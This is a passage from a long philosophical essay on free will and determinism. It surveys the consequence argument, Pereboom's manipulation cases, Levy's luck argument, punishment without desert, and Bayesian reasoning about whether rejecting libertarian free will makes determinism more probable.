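In the judge's case, "make L false" can therefore mean two things. If it means doing something that would itself break a law or cause a breach, premise 6 is true but premise 5 is doubtful. Raising his hand would have conflicted with H and L taken together, but on Lewis's view, the small departure from the actual laws would have come just before the judge's decision, and raising it would not have caused that departure. If "make L false" means only doing something that would have required slightly different laws, premise 5 is acceptable, but a compatibilist can deny premise 6.

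The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Lewis shows compatibilists need not credit anyone with magical powers. But it also sees some force in the incompatibilist's complaint that even the weaker ability is hard to believe in, since it is natural to think that we can do only what the actual past and laws allow. Lewis's reply therefore defends compatibilism against a charge of absurdity but gives incompatibilists little reason to change their minds.

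Beebee, in *Lewis’s response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, agrees with Lewis that acting freely in a deterministic world would not require the ability to perform miracles. But she thinks that, given his view of laws, he cannot rule out that we have this ability. She would solve the problem with a broadly conditional account of abilities, which incompatibilists tend to reject. *Breakin’ the Law* accepts that a reply like Lewis's answers the consequence argument, but maintains that the reply does not answer a stronger argument for incompatibilism.

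### What each incompatibilist has to add

Even if the consequence argument works, it shows only that we lack free will if determinism is true. In his 1975 paper, van Inwagen says that he will not try to establish whether determinism is true or whether we have free will. He also notes that determinism would be false if the laws of physics were vague, for example if they implied only that momentum is "pretty nearly conserved" in every nuclear reaction. The argument could be sound in a world with such laws, but it would not show that anyone there lacked free will.

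The table shows what follows when someone accepts the conclusion and adds a further premise.

| Further premise | Who adds it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism is true. | Hard determinist | Nobody has free will. |
| Someone has free will. | Libertarian | Determinism is false. |
| None | Agnostic | Nothing about whether determinism is true or whether anyone is free. |
| Nobody has free will. | Someone trying to reach step 4 | Nothing about whether determinism is true. |

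The consequence argument therefore cannot establish determinism, so the hard determinist needs separate evidence about the world. According to the philosopher Gregg Caruso's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hard determinism received its classic statement when Newtonian physics was dominant. It has very few defenders now, largely because the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics casts doubt on determinism without refuting it. Some people who deny free will, such as the biologist Robert Sapolsky, look for that evidence in what shapes human behavior.

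Libertarians have to argue that we are free. Van Inwagen describes one such argument, which starts from ordinary moral judgments. If Jane should not have lied, she should have done something else, so she was able to do something else. If incompatibilism is true, a single true judgment of this kind would refute determinism. That may seem too easy a way to learn about the laws of nature. Someone with strong evidence for determinism could run the argument in reverse and conclude that nobody ever should have done anything other than what they did. Incompatibilism alone does not settle which conclusion is right.

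Someone who is agnostic about determinism can accept the consequence argument without concluding that we lack free will. If her only reason for doubting free will is that determinism might be true, she should suspend judgment about free will too. But she may have other reasons to deny free will.

### The "genuine moral sceptic"

P. F. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, describes someone with such reasons. (He was Galen Strawson's father.) He begins with two familiar parties. "Pessimists" believe that if determinism is true, nobody is morally responsible and we are not justified in punishing or blaming anyone. "Optimists" believe that these practices would survive. He then mentions a less common opinion, that of the "genuine moral sceptic", who believes that the ideas of guilt, blame and responsibility are confused whether determinism is true or not. The skeptic's reasoning is:

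1. If determinism is true, nobody is morally responsible.
2. If determinism is false, nobody is morally responsible.
3. Determinism is either true or false.
4. So nobody is morally responsible.

The argument is valid, and someone with no opinion about physics can use it. A determinist could use it too, but would not need premise 2. P. F. Strawson, who was not a skeptic, placed himself in another party, those who do not know what the thesis of determinism is.

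Premise 2 is a very strong claim, because determinism could be false in many ways. To defend it, a skeptic has to show that no kind of indeterminism could help give us free will, or at least no kind that we are likely to find in ourselves.

### Plum and the neuroscientists

Derk Pereboom defends the more cautious version. His view, hard incompatibilism, is that we lack free will both if our acts are determined by factors beyond our control and if they are undetermined in the ways that the most plausible kinds of libertarianism require. By free will he means the control a person needs for *basic desert*. The *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* explains that a wrongdoer deserves blame in this sense just because she did wrong and understood that it was wrong, not because blaming her would do any good.

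Pereboom does not rely on the consequence argument, because he thinks people can be blameworthy without having been able to avoid what they did. He supports this with a case like Frankfurt's. Joe is thinking of claiming a tax deduction that he knows is illegal. He could decide against it only if he first paid closer attention to his moral reasons, which he could do at any time. If he did, a device in his brain that he doesn't know about would make him decide to cheat anyway. Joe never pays that much attention and cheats on his own. Pereboom thinks Joe is to blame, although he had no way out that he could have known about.

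Critics of Frankfurt's original example objected that it works only if something determines the person's choice, and incompatibilists would not accept that a person is blameworthy for a determined choice. In Joe's case, nothing determines the choice. His inattention at one moment does not settle what he will do, because he could still become more attentive a moment later.

Pereboom's main argument against compatibilism is about manipulation. In four cases, Professor Plum decides to kill a woman named White for his own advantage, and does so. Each time, he meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed. Selfish reasons usually weigh heavily with him, so the decision is in character. His desire to kill her is not irresistible, and he wants to act on it. He also responds to reasons, and would have decided differently if he had expected much worse consequences for himself.

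- In Case 1, neuroscientists who can alter his brain by a kind of radio press a button just before he starts to think. This makes his reasoning selfish enough that he is certain to decide to kill White, which he would not otherwise have done.
- In Case 2, neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, intending that he would make this decision in these circumstances.
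- In Case 3, the training practices of his community had the same effect, before he was able to resist them.
- In Case 4, Plum grew up normally in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything, including his decision.

Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in Case 1. He challenges compatibilists to find a difference between any case and the next that could make Plum responsible. The most obvious difference is that other people bring about the decision in the first three cases but not in the last. Pereboom answers that Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that formed by chance, with no designer, had affected his brain in the same way. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of the cases, and that the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decisions.

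Some compatibilists reply that the cases differ in a relevant way. They might say that the button in Case 1 interferes with Plum's thinking too abruptly for the decision to be his own. This is plausible, but it does not help much with Case 2, where he has been selfish all his life. Michael McKenna instead begins with Case 4, where he says it is not clear that Plum lacks responsibility. If the cases do not differ in any way that matters, it is not clear that Plum lacks responsibility in Case 1 either.

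Pereboom responds that we should approach Case 4 with an open mind, and that Case 1 may then help us decide. The dispute depends on which judgment is more secure. Many people are surer about the button than about determinism, which favors Pereboom. But a compatibilist who is already confident that ordinary people deserve blame, whatever the laws of nature are like, can reasonably resist his conclusion.

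Pereboom stipulates that Case 4 takes place in a deterministic world. He uses the case to examine how determinism would affect responsibility, and does not claim that our world is deterministic.

### The disappearing agent

The other half of Pereboom's view concerns undetermined choices. His "disappearing agent" argument is a version of the luck objection, and is aimed at event-causal libertarians such as Balaguer. Suppose that a woman's moral reasons favor a decision, her self-interest opposes it, and the two are equally strong. On the event-causal view:

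1. Only earlier events, such as her having certain beliefs and desires, are causally relevant to whether she makes the decision.
2. These events give it a probability of about 50 percent and do not settle whether it will happen.
3. So nothing settles whether it will happen.
4. So neither she nor anything about her settles it.
5. Basic desert requires that she, or something about her, settle it.
6. So she lacks the control that basic desert requires.

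Balaguer can object to premise 5, since his account of control is less demanding. But the premise concerns only the control needed for basic desert, so he would have to show that his kind of control is enough to make someone deserve blame, which is harder than showing that it is worth having.

Pereboom does not think every undetermined choice would have this problem. He allows that agent causation would give the woman the control she needs, but he rejects it because it fits badly with physics. If the laws are deterministic, free decisions would have to produce exactly the movements in the brain that the laws already required, which would be an incredible coincidence.

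He argues that probabilistic laws do not remove the problem. If the physical parts of 10,000 possible actions each have a probability of 0.32, given the earlier state of the world, the laws lead us to expect about 3,200 of the actions to occur, and almost certainly between 3,000 and 3,400. But if people are free to choose either way each time, nothing seems to keep the total in that range, so it would be a coincidence if their choices kept matching the statistics.

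A defender of agent causation could answer that free choices do not match the probabilities given by physical laws. This is a claim about what happens in brains, and experiments could in principle support it. So Pereboom, unlike an impossibilist, can say what evidence would count against his position. He also doesn't need evidence that determinism is true.

### Levy's argument from luck

Neil Levy, who does not see determinism as the threat to free will, puts the blame on luck. According to Hill, in *What’s Luck Got to Do with the Luck Pincer?*, he does not think that a limited amount of indeterminism is a threat by itself either. In Levy's words, "It is not ontology that rules out free will, it is luck". His argument, which he calls the luck pincer, has two premises:

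1. Every morally significant act involves constitutive luck, present luck or both.
2. Each of these kinds of luck rules out moral responsibility.
3. So nobody is morally responsible for any morally significant act.

Constitutive luck is luck in the kind of person one is, such as having a good memory or violent parents. Present luck is luck around the time of the choice, as when someone's mood affects which reasons occur to her or her attention wanders at the wrong moment. For Levy, something can be lucky for someone only if it matters to her and she lacks direct control over it. It must also be either an event that could easily have failed to happen, like winning a lottery, or a trait that varies a good deal among people, like being a genius.

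Levy directs the argument against compatibilists as well as libertarians. Some compatibilists say that people become responsible for their characters by gradually reshaping them. Levy replies that how people reshape their characters depends either on the characters they started with, which were a matter of luck, or on luck at the time, and that more luck cannot undo the effects of luck.

Hill rejects both premises. He challenges the first with the example of Smith, who is alone when he comes across a badly injured man and calls an ambulance. Smith has direct control over whether he calls, and he would have called in nearly all similar situations. His decision required only ordinary sympathy and moral understanding, which are too common to count as lucky under Levy's definition. The example shows that the definition does not cover everything Levy needs it to. It is weaker evidence that Smith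 deserves praise, because he did not choose those common traits either.

Hill's case against the second premise is stronger. Ginny gives a large sum to charity, partly because she happened to walk past an advertisement. In 30 percent of the situations most like hers, she would not have given. Perhaps she deserves less credit than someone who would almost always have given, but it is hard to see why she deserves none, since she acted on her own reasons, such as wanting people to have clean water. Similarly, the chess player Magnus Carlsen was lucky to be born with an extraordinary memory, but many of his strongest opponents have one too, and he has spent much of his life working on his game.

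Levy has conceded that he cannot say what about luck undermines responsibility. Hill suspects that people find the luck pincer convincing because they are thinking of an older argument. That argument holds that responsibility requires control, and that nobody controls either the causes that formed their character or an undetermined event in their brain. Hill allows that this may be correct, but considers it a restatement of the traditional problem of free will. If he is right, Levy has not found a new argument for skepticism, but the older argument does not require determinism to be true either.

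Caruso combines these positions, holding that luck rules out free will and that determinism and indeterminism would each rule it out too. His new book, *How to Live Well Without Free Will*, is about how people who accept this can still have love and friendship and make good choices. In *369*, an episode of his podcast, the physicist Sean Carroll (2026) introduces Caruso as someone who thinks it makes no difference to free will whether determinism is true. Caruso defines free will as a kind of control over action, and he does not deny that people make choices. According to Carroll, Caruso wants to reject free will because of what follows from believing in it, particularly the idea that people might deserve punishment. Carroll finds that he and Caruso disagree mainly about terminology. That can be true of a skeptic and a compatibilist if the compatibilist also gives up basic desert. If she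 keeps it, they have a substantive disagreement about whether a wrongdoer deserves to suffer.

### Does the case against deserved punishment need determinism?

The skeptics' argument against retributive punishment, which inflicts harm on people because they deserve it, is short:

1. It is just to punish someone because he deserves it only if he had the control that basic desert requires.
2. Nobody has that control.
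3. So it is never just to punish someone because he deserves it.

Determinism could support premise 2 if incompatibilism is true, but so could Pereboom's arguments, Levy's, or Galen Strawson's regress. So Coyne does not need to establish determinism to support his view of crime and punishment, though he does need one of these arguments against compatibilism. Some skeptics use a weaker premise, that in any particular case we lack good enough reason to believe the person had this control. This may be enough if we should not harm people as punishment without good evidence that they deserve it.

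Skeptics can still support locking people up for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists preventing offenders from doing more harm, reforming them and deterring others. Van Inwagen imagines a thief, Alfred, protesting that events before his birth determined his crime. A compatibilist can answer that this doesn't make punishing him any less effective, and so can a skeptic. The answer would also be true under probabilistic laws, as long as the threat of prison makes theft less likely.

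P. F. Strawson's pessimists complain that effectiveness is "not even the right sort" of basis for punishment as we understand it. A skeptic can agree, because she wants to replace punishment as we understand it. But she needs some other limit on what the state may do. If deterrence were all that mattered, it could justify punishing an innocent man whom everyone believed guilty. Pereboom appeals to our right to protect ourselves from people disposed to harm us, which would not normally apply to the innocent man. But giving up desert does not by itself make sentences milder, because their severity also depends on what protects people and how much harm we may do to one person for the sake of others.

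Blame would change in a similar way. P. F. Strawson observes that if someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but I will resent it much more if it was contempt. A skeptic can still recognize this difference. On Pereboom's account, we can ask the man why he did it and try to show him that he should change. The aims are to protect others, repair the relationship and improve his character. Pereboom would replace resentment with feelings such as disappointment or sorrow, which do not imply that the man deserves to suffer.

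The reasons for skepticism affect what could overturn it. If scientists discovered that human decisions are undetermined, a hard determinist would lose her reason for opposing retributive punishment, though she would not yet have a reason to support it. Pereboom would want to know whether people themselves caused those decisions in the way agent causation requires. Levy would say that luck still ruled out desert, and Galen Strawson would say that nobody had created the character that led to the decisions.

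## Does rejecting libertarian free will make determinism more probable?

An argument that fails as a proof can still provide good evidence for its conclusion. Wet streets do not prove that it has rained, because a street-cleaning truck may have wet them, but they make it more likely that it has. So someone could accept that the absence of free will does not entail determinism and still think that rejecting libertarian free will makes determinism more probable.

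Rejecting libertarian free will gives determinism some support. Libertarian free will requires indeterminism, so ruling it out removes one way for determinism to be false. Determinism could still be false in other ways, such as through random events that nobody controls, and the effect on determinism's probability depends on how likely those are.

### The calculation

Probability here means a person's degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Let D be the claim that determinism is true, L the claim that we have libertarian free will, and N the claim that determinism is false but we lack libertarian free will. Exactly one of D, L and N is true.

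P(D | not-L) is the probability of D on the supposition that L is false. By definition,

P(D | not-L) = P(D and not-L) / P(not-L).

D entails not-L, so "D and not-L" is true in exactly the same cases as D alone. The top of the fraction is therefore P(D). The bottom is 1 − P(L), which gives

P(D | not-L) = P(D) / (1 − P(L)).

If L had a nonzero initial probability, the denominator is less than 1, so the probability of D rises unless it was already zero.

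Suppose Ines gives D a probability of 0.3, L 0.2 and N 0.5. These numbers are illustrative; realistic ones would depend partly on the evidence from physics. A source she trusts completely then tells her only that L is false. D rises to 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and N rises to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this kind of update as dropping confidence in what the evidence excludes to zero, then scaling up confidence in everything else.

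The scaling-up does not favor D over N, because their ratio is 3 to 5 both before and after Ines hears the news. The same thing happens in a raffle with 30 red tickets, 20 white and 50 blue. If you hold all the red tickets and hear that the winning ticket is not white, your chances improve, but a blue ticket is still more likely to win.

Ruling out L makes D more probable than one half only if P(D) was more than half of 1 − P(L). Since 1 − P(L) equals P(D) + P(N), D must already have been more probable than N. Someone who starts with D at 0.4, L at 0.3 and N at 0.3 ends with D at about 0.57, so she now thinks determinism is probably true, which she did not think before. Someone who assumes that free choices are the only possible exception to determinism starts with N at zero, so ruling out L makes her certain of D.

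### Failing to find an account

Many people reject libertarian free will only because nobody has given a coherent account of it, which does not rule it out. How strongly this failure counts against libertarian free will depends on how likely the failure would be if such free will existed.

In a 2021 exchange on Econlib, an economics website, a reader gives the example of looking for an intruder in your house. Finding nobody should make you less confident that someone is there if you searched every room, but not if you just sat in your chair. The economist Bryan Caplan agrees that a lack of evidence counts only if you could have found some, but adds that an intruder's failure to show himself may be evidence even if you stay in the chair.

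Philosophers have searched for an account of libertarian free will, but a correct one might be very hard to find. Suppose Ines thinks the failure to find a coherent account had a probability of 0.6 if L is true and 0.9 if L is false. (The second figure is less than 1 because someone might have given a coherent account of a freedom that nobody has.) To update her views, she multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the failure if that hypothesis is true, then divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.84.

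| | Before | Probability of the failure | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism (D) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | about 0.32 |
| Libertarian free will (L) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | about 0.14 |
| Indeterminism without it (N) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | about 0.54 |

D has gained about two percentage points, and its ratio to N is still 3 to 5. If Ines were more confident that a search would have succeeded, the failure would count more heavily against L. But D could not rise above 0.375, the figure it reaches when she rules out L altogether.

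### It depends on what one learns

So far, Ines has learned nothing that helps her choose between D and N. But in practice, people reject libertarian free will for a particular reason, and that reason can favor D or N.

Suppose Ines started with a probability of 0.4 that some human choices are undetermined. She thought it equally likely that people could or could not control such choices, whatever the laws of nature are like, so she gave L a probability of 0.2. The other 0.2 went to undetermined choices that nobody controls, which are part of N. The remaining 0.3 of N went to worlds where the only undetermined events are things like atomic decay.

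Now the luck objection convinces her that nobody could control an undetermined choice. She has learned nothing about whether choices are undetermined, so her probability that they are should stay at 0.4. All the probability she had given to L now goes to undetermined choices that nobody controls, and D stays at 0.3.

If she had instead learned that no human choices are undetermined, she would have ruled out both kinds of undetermined choice, and the probability of D would have risen to 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

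| What Ines learns | Determinism | Indeterminism |
|---|---|---|
| Only that nobody has libertarian free will | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| That nobody could control an undetermined choice | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| That no human choices are undetermined | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The usual objection to libertarianism is about control. Accepting it gives someone with starting views like Ines's no reason to raise the probability of determinism, even slightly, to 0.375.

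The result is similar if the idea of libertarian free will is contradictory. The standard rules of probability give every contradiction a probability of zero. A perfect reasoner would therefore have given L a probability of zero from the start. The formula would then give P(D) / (1 − 0) = P(D), so ruling out L would not change the probability of determinism.

Real people are often unsure whether an idea is contradictory. In *Free Will, Resiliency and Flip-flopping*, Cain (2019) gives the example of a large collection of tiles arranged in a rectangle with several equal rows. He has checked that 421 is prime, so he concludes without counting that there are not 421 tiles. If a careful count found 421, he would decide he had made an arithmetic mistake. He can therefore be slightly less than certain that 421 is prime, even though it could not have failed to be.

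Ines could be unsure about libertarian free will in the same way. If she then finds a contradiction in the idea of controlling an undetermined choice, she has corrected an error in her own thinking but learned nothing about the laws of nature. She should now assign 0.3 to D and 0.7 to N, as a perfect reasoner with her evidence would have done all along.

### Van Inwagen's argument from responsibility

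Ines had some reason to believe in undetermined choices apart from libertarian free will. Other people believe in them only because they are sure that we are free or responsible. Van Inwagen gave an argument of this kind in his 1983 book *An Essay on Free Will*. In outline, it is:

1. People are sometimes morally responsible for what happens.
2. They could not be if nobody had ever been able to act otherwise.
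3. If determinism is true, nobody has ever been able to act otherwise.
4. So determinism is false.

Premise 3 is the conclusion of the consequence argument. Premise 2 relies on the idea that a person at fault should have acted differently, and so must have been able to. In his 2025 paper, van Inwagen supports the step from "should have" to "able to" with an example. Henry promises to feed van Inwagen's cat but visits the President at Camp David instead, and the cat starves. If Henry should have stayed, the right advice, had he asked for it, would have been "You should stay and feed the cat." But van Inwagen thinks this can be the right advice only if Henry is able to stay.

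In a case like Frankfurt's, a neurosurgeon would have kept Henry from staying but never needs to act. Van Inwagen accepts the implication that it is then not true that Henry should have stayed. Many people will still blame Henry for leaving, and anyone who does has grounds to doubt premise 2.

Even people who accept all the premises may find it odd to draw a conclusion about physics from a case involving a dead cat. In van Inwagen's statement of this objection, an opponent calls indeterminism "a thesis about the motion of particles of matter in the void" and says that only science could test it. Van Inwagen replies that a similar objection would threaten nearly everything we believe. If most of our ordinary beliefs are true, then no all-powerful being is deceiving us about almost everything. No investigation could show directly that there is no such being, but we do not usually give up our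 ordinary beliefs for that reason.

In *The Argument from Moral Responsibility*, Maier thinks the two cases differ. He imagines a psychiatrist, Jones, who testifies that Smith is responsible for a crime. Jones accepts that Smith would not be responsible if he had a certain brain lesion, but she has no idea whether he has it. She evidently does not know that he is responsible. She also can't use the claim that he is responsible to show that he doesn't have the lesion, because she has to find out about the lesion first.

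Maier argues that if determinism would excuse people too, we must likewise know independently that it is false before we can know that anyone is responsible. So people who have no other evidence against determinism cannot use responsibility to refute it, even if every premise of the argument is true. He thinks beliefs about ordinary objects don't have this problem because we can see our hands, whereas we have to infer that someone is to blame.

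Maier's principle is persuasive for the lesion, which only some people have and doctors can test for. It is harder to accept for determinism, which would excuse everybody at once. An incompatibilist with no evidence from physics would have to admit that she does not know whether anyone has ever been to blame for anything. Van Inwagen could reasonably treat that as an objection to the principle.

The disagreement can also be stated in terms of probability. If Ines is certain that responsibility requires indeterminism, she can't consider responsibility more probable than indeterminism. If she gives determinism a probability of 0.3, she can give responsibility at most 0.7. If she also gives a probability of 0.95 to people being responsible for some things, she has to lower her probability for determinism to 0.05 or less, become less sure of responsibility, or doubt incompatibilism. Van Inwagen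 takes the first option, while Maier's argument implies that she is not entitled to take it without other evidence.

Todd and Rabern's *Resisting the Epistemic Argument for Compatibilism* sets out David Lewis's argument against incompatibilism. Lewis holds that we know we are free, but that for all we know everything is determined. So for all we know, we are free and everything is determined, and he concludes that freedom and determinism are compatible.

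The last step is doubtful because something we haven't ruled out may still be impossible. Cain imagines someone long ago who was 90 percent sure that bats are mammals, thought there was a 10 percent chance that they are birds, and knew that no mammal could be a bird. She hadn't ruled out that bats are birds, but she should have thought it was most likely impossible. In the same way, an incompatibilist can accept a small chance that we are both free and determined while thinking that compatibilism is probably false.

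Van Inwagen does leave such a chance. According to Audi's review of his book, *van Inwagen, AN ESSAY ON FREE WILL* (1986), van Inwagen finds no good arguments for determinism but grants that science could supply compelling ones, and only then would he become a compatibilist. Fischer objects in *Free Will and Theism* (2016), edited by Kevin Timpe and Daniel Speak, that any reason to give up a premise of the consequence argument after such a discovery must already exist today. Cain answers with the example of the tiles. A count of 421 would give him a reason to doubt his arithmetic, but he has no such reason before anyone has counted. This seems right, so van Inwagen can hold his view firmly while saying what would change his mind.

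### Losing a reason and gaining one

Suppose Vera knows nothing about physics but is convinced by the argument from responsibility. She gives L a probability of 0.9, and D and N 0.05 each. Later she becomes certain that nobody has libertarian free will. By the formula, her probability for D rises to 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5.

Vera's probability for determinism rises from 5 to 50 percent because she has lost a reason to think it false, which leaves her undecided. Even such a large rise isn't a sign of evidence for determinism here, since N has also risen to 50 percent and she has no more reason than before to prefer one to the other. Similarly, a detective might learn that a train ticket that seemed to show a suspect was out of town belongs to someone else. The man is a suspect again, but the detective has no new evidence that he committed the crime.

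People who have other reasons to doubt determinism would not shift as far toward it as Vera. Van Inwagen remarks in his 2009 textbook that physics no longer supports determinism, at least on the usual view among physicists. If he gave up the argument from responsibility, he would still have that reason to doubt determinism.

Evidence supports determinism only if it is more likely when determinism is true than when it is false. Caplan says, for example, that the more predictable behavior turns out to be, the more probable determinism becomes, at least slightly. The luck objection doesn't support determinism, because it would be just as strong if atoms moved randomly as if determinism were true.

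## Should determinism be presumed until it is disproved?

A determinist may reply that he doesn't need the failure of libertarianism as evidence, because it is sensible to presume determinism until someone disproves it. On his view, free will seemed to be the main reason to doubt determinism, and without that reason we should believe it again.

"Default position" can mean at least three things:

- A belief that one is entitled to hold until someone gives a reason against it. Most people treat their memories of breakfast this way.
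- A working assumption of research. Air crash investigators assume that every crash has a cause they can find, because otherwise they might stop looking too soon.
- Whatever remains after one has ruled out the alternatives. If only two people had keys to a safe and one of them was abroad, the other must have opened it.

Rejecting libertarian free will does not make determinism the default, because libertarian free will is only one of its rivals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some influential philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright and Bas van Fraassen, think there are no universal, exceptionless laws of nature. If they are right, determinism is false whether or not anyone has free will.

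### Does everything have a sufficient reason?

The best case for believing in determinism without evidence starts from the idea that nothing happens without a reason, which Leibniz called the principle of sufficient reason. In its unrestricted form, the principle holds that every fact has a sufficient reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2010) gives the example of a market trader who charges one customer five dollars a pound for cucumbers, the next one dollar and a third ten dollars. The customers will want to know why, and few would accept that there is no reason.

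Leibniz used the principle to argue for determinism, among many other things. Applied to van Inwagen's Alice, who told the truth when she could have lied, the argument might run:

1. Every fact has a sufficient reason.
2. If Alice could have lied given exactly the same past and laws, then the past and the laws are not a sufficient reason for her telling the truth.
3. Nothing else could be a sufficient reason for it.
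4. So Alice could not have lied given exactly the same past and laws.

If this works for Alice, it works for every other event. But premise 3 does not follow from the principle of sufficient reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the principle could also be true because God wills things to be exactly as they are. If God chose each event separately and for a good reason, everything would have a sufficient reason, but the past and the laws of nature would not entail the future.

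Determinism could also be true if the principle were false. In a deterministic world, the initial state and the laws entail everything that happens later, but there may be no reason why the initial state was as it was. A determinist who accepts this has given up premise 1 and has to explain why the beginning of the universe can lack a sufficient reason when the decay of an atom cannot.

Some defenders of the principle would refuse to make an exception for the beginning. They could argue that any restriction would need a reason, so the unrestricted principle is the default. But although we can reasonably expect people to have reasons for their beliefs, including those about which facts have explanations, it does not follow that every event has a reason for happening.

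Attempts to prove the principle have mostly failed. Leibniz defined a thing's "requisites" as the conditions it needs in order to exist, and argued that when all of them are in place, the thing must exist. Someone who believes in chance will deny this, because she thinks an atom may have everything it needs in order to decay today and still not decay. Leibniz's follower Christian Wolff argued that if a thing existed without a reason, it would exist because of nothing, which is absurd. Kant objected that Wolff was using "nothing" in two senses. If a thing exists because of nothing, it has no reason for existing, but it doesn't follow that something called "nothing" is the reason, just as "nobody opened the door" doesn't mean that someone called Nobody opened it.

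Leibniz also appealed to experience, arguing that we know of many facts that have a sufficient reason and of none that lack one. But it is hard to see how we could ever recognize a fact that lacks one, since we might always have missed a reason. We should therefore expect to know of no exceptions, whether or not there are any.

The principle still has defenders. Della Rocca (2023) argues in *A New Defense of the Principle of Sufficient Reason* that one of Leibniz's arguments for it succeeds and that the argument's disputed premise can be supported without begging the question. But philosophers have used the principle to argue for much more than determinism, including that God exists, that no two things are exactly alike and that the actual world is the only possible one. Anyone who doubts these conclusions has a reason to doubt the principle and cannot simply presume it is true.

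### Is causal law self-evident?

The philosopher W. D. Ross relied on a narrower principle, the law of causation, in a lecture replying to Broad. He argued that a thing's state at a given moment must depend on something, whether in the thing itself or elsewhere in the universe. He thought this was "as self-evident as anything could be".

Broad had suggested that a thing's properties might confine its later states within narrow limits without fixing them exactly. Ross answered that this means accepting causes for the general features of events but denying them for the details, which he thought arbitrary. He wrote that it would be more rational to agree with Hume that all events are "entirely loose and separate".

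Broad's suggestion isn't arbitrary if laws can be probabilistic. Half of any large sample of radium-226 decays in about 1,600 years, while half of a similar sample of uranium-238 takes about 4.5 billion. Even if nothing fixes when a particular atom decays, its chance of decaying in a given period depends greatly on which isotope it is. Its decay would then depend partly on what came before, without being completely determined.

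Ross conceded that experience can neither prove nor disprove the law of causation. Strictly speaking, it cannot even confirm the law, because under the law a difference between two events *must* be caused by some other difference, and we observe only what happens. His case therefore rests entirely on the claim that the law is self-evident. Broad had considered the question carefully and did not find determinism self-evident. If we are entitled to a belief only until someone gives a reason against it, Ross cannot answer Broad by appealing to that entitlement.

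### Does experience presuppose causal law?

In the *Second Analogy* of his *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant argues that all changes conform to "the law of the connection of cause and effect". He tries to show that we could not experience events without presupposing this law. If he was right, we would be unusually well justified in believing it, since even someone collecting evidence against it would have to presuppose it.

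One of his examples compares looking at a house with watching a ship move downstream. I may see the roof of the house before the ground floor, but I could have looked in the opposite order. With the ship, I see it upstream first and then downstream, and this order is not up to me. In outline, his argument is:

1. To experience something as an event, and not merely have one perception after another, I must think of the order of my perceptions as fixed.
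2. I can think of it as fixed only if I presuppose that the event has a cause.
3. So I must think of every event I experience as having a cause.
4. So in the world as we can experience it, every event has a cause.

Cao, in *A Defense of the Second Analogy*, quotes P. F. Strawson's complaint that Kant's argument is "a non sequitur of numbing grossness". Strawson accused Kant of moving from one kind of necessity to another. If a ship was upstream first, and I saw each position as the ship reached it, then I had to see it upstream first. That necessity concerns my perceptions, so it does not follow that the ship had to move downstream. Cao replies that Strawson misunderstood Kant's strategy.

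Even if Kant's argument succeeds, it may not support determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Kant and Hume on Causality* describes Lewis White Beck's influential distinction between the principle that every event has some cause and the principle that the same cause always has the same effect. Beck thought Kant was trying to prove only the first. Anscombe's bomb satisfies that principle, because the explosion has a cause even though nothing determined that it would happen. Scholars still disagree about whether Kant also accepted the second principle, and Kannisto, in *Kant on the Necessity of Causal Relations*, also looks for the answer in other parts of the *Critique*.

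Kant also limited his conclusion to things we can experience in space and time, while determinism is a claim about everything. Experience probably does not require every detail of the world to follow strict laws. Stevenson (2014), in *Who's afraid of determinism?*, accepts for the sake of argument that we could not experience an objective world without a general framework of causes, but denies that this framework has to be deterministic. We could still tell that a ship was moving downstream even if a few atoms in its hull decayed at random.

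The French philosopher Émilie du Châtelet made a related argument in 1740. She was certain that everything in her room was as she had left it, because nobody had been in since. If things could happen without a sufficient reason, she thought, this certainty would be an illusion, since the room might have turned itself upside down. That would be a serious worry if anything could happen with any probability, but probabilistic laws can make such an event so unlikely that nobody needs to consider it. The physicist Arthur Eddington, who believed in chance, admitted that the particles in a billiard ball might all happen to move off together, but thought this so improbable that he would not believe it if he saw it.

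### Determinism as a policy for research

Kant called the determinist principle "regulative", meaning roughly that it guides inquiry. According to Bennett (1963), in *The Status of Determinism*, Kant partly meant that nobody can conclusively prove or disprove the principle. We cannot prove it because a new event that does not fit it may always turn up, and we cannot disprove it because an event whose cause we have long failed to find may still have one that we have not thought of.

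The American philosopher Brand Blanshard (1961) emphasizes this second point in *The Case for Determinism*. Most of his paper answers three arguments for indeterminism: that we feel free, that physics has abandoned determinism, and that morality makes no sense without free choices. Good answers to these arguments would support believing determinism only if we should have believed it to begin with.

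Blanshard starts there because of the history of science. He argues that scientists made progress because, when they did not know the cause of something, they assumed it had one and kept looking. Concluding that an event has no determining cause just because nobody has found one would be "practically uncourageous" and a non sequitur.

He is right about the non sequitur. But it is also a non sequitur to conclude that a determining cause exists because nobody has ruled one out. His point about courage concerns what scientists should do, not what is true. A mountain rescue team may search for a missing climber as if she were alive even if they think she is probably dead, because stopping too soon would be much worse than searching in vain. That is a good reason to search, but it isn't evidence that she is alive.

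The causes scientists find are often not sufficient ones, so the policy's success in finding so many is not necessarily evidence for determinism. Blanshard describes how the Victorian scientist Francis Galton kept a notebook of important choices he had made with a full feeling of freedom. Shortly after each choice, he looked for hidden influences on it, and he found them so easily that he became a determinist. But to show that the influences determined a choice, Galton would have had to show that he could not have chosen differently under exactly the same influences. He could not show that from his notebook, because no choice came up twice in exactly the same conditions.

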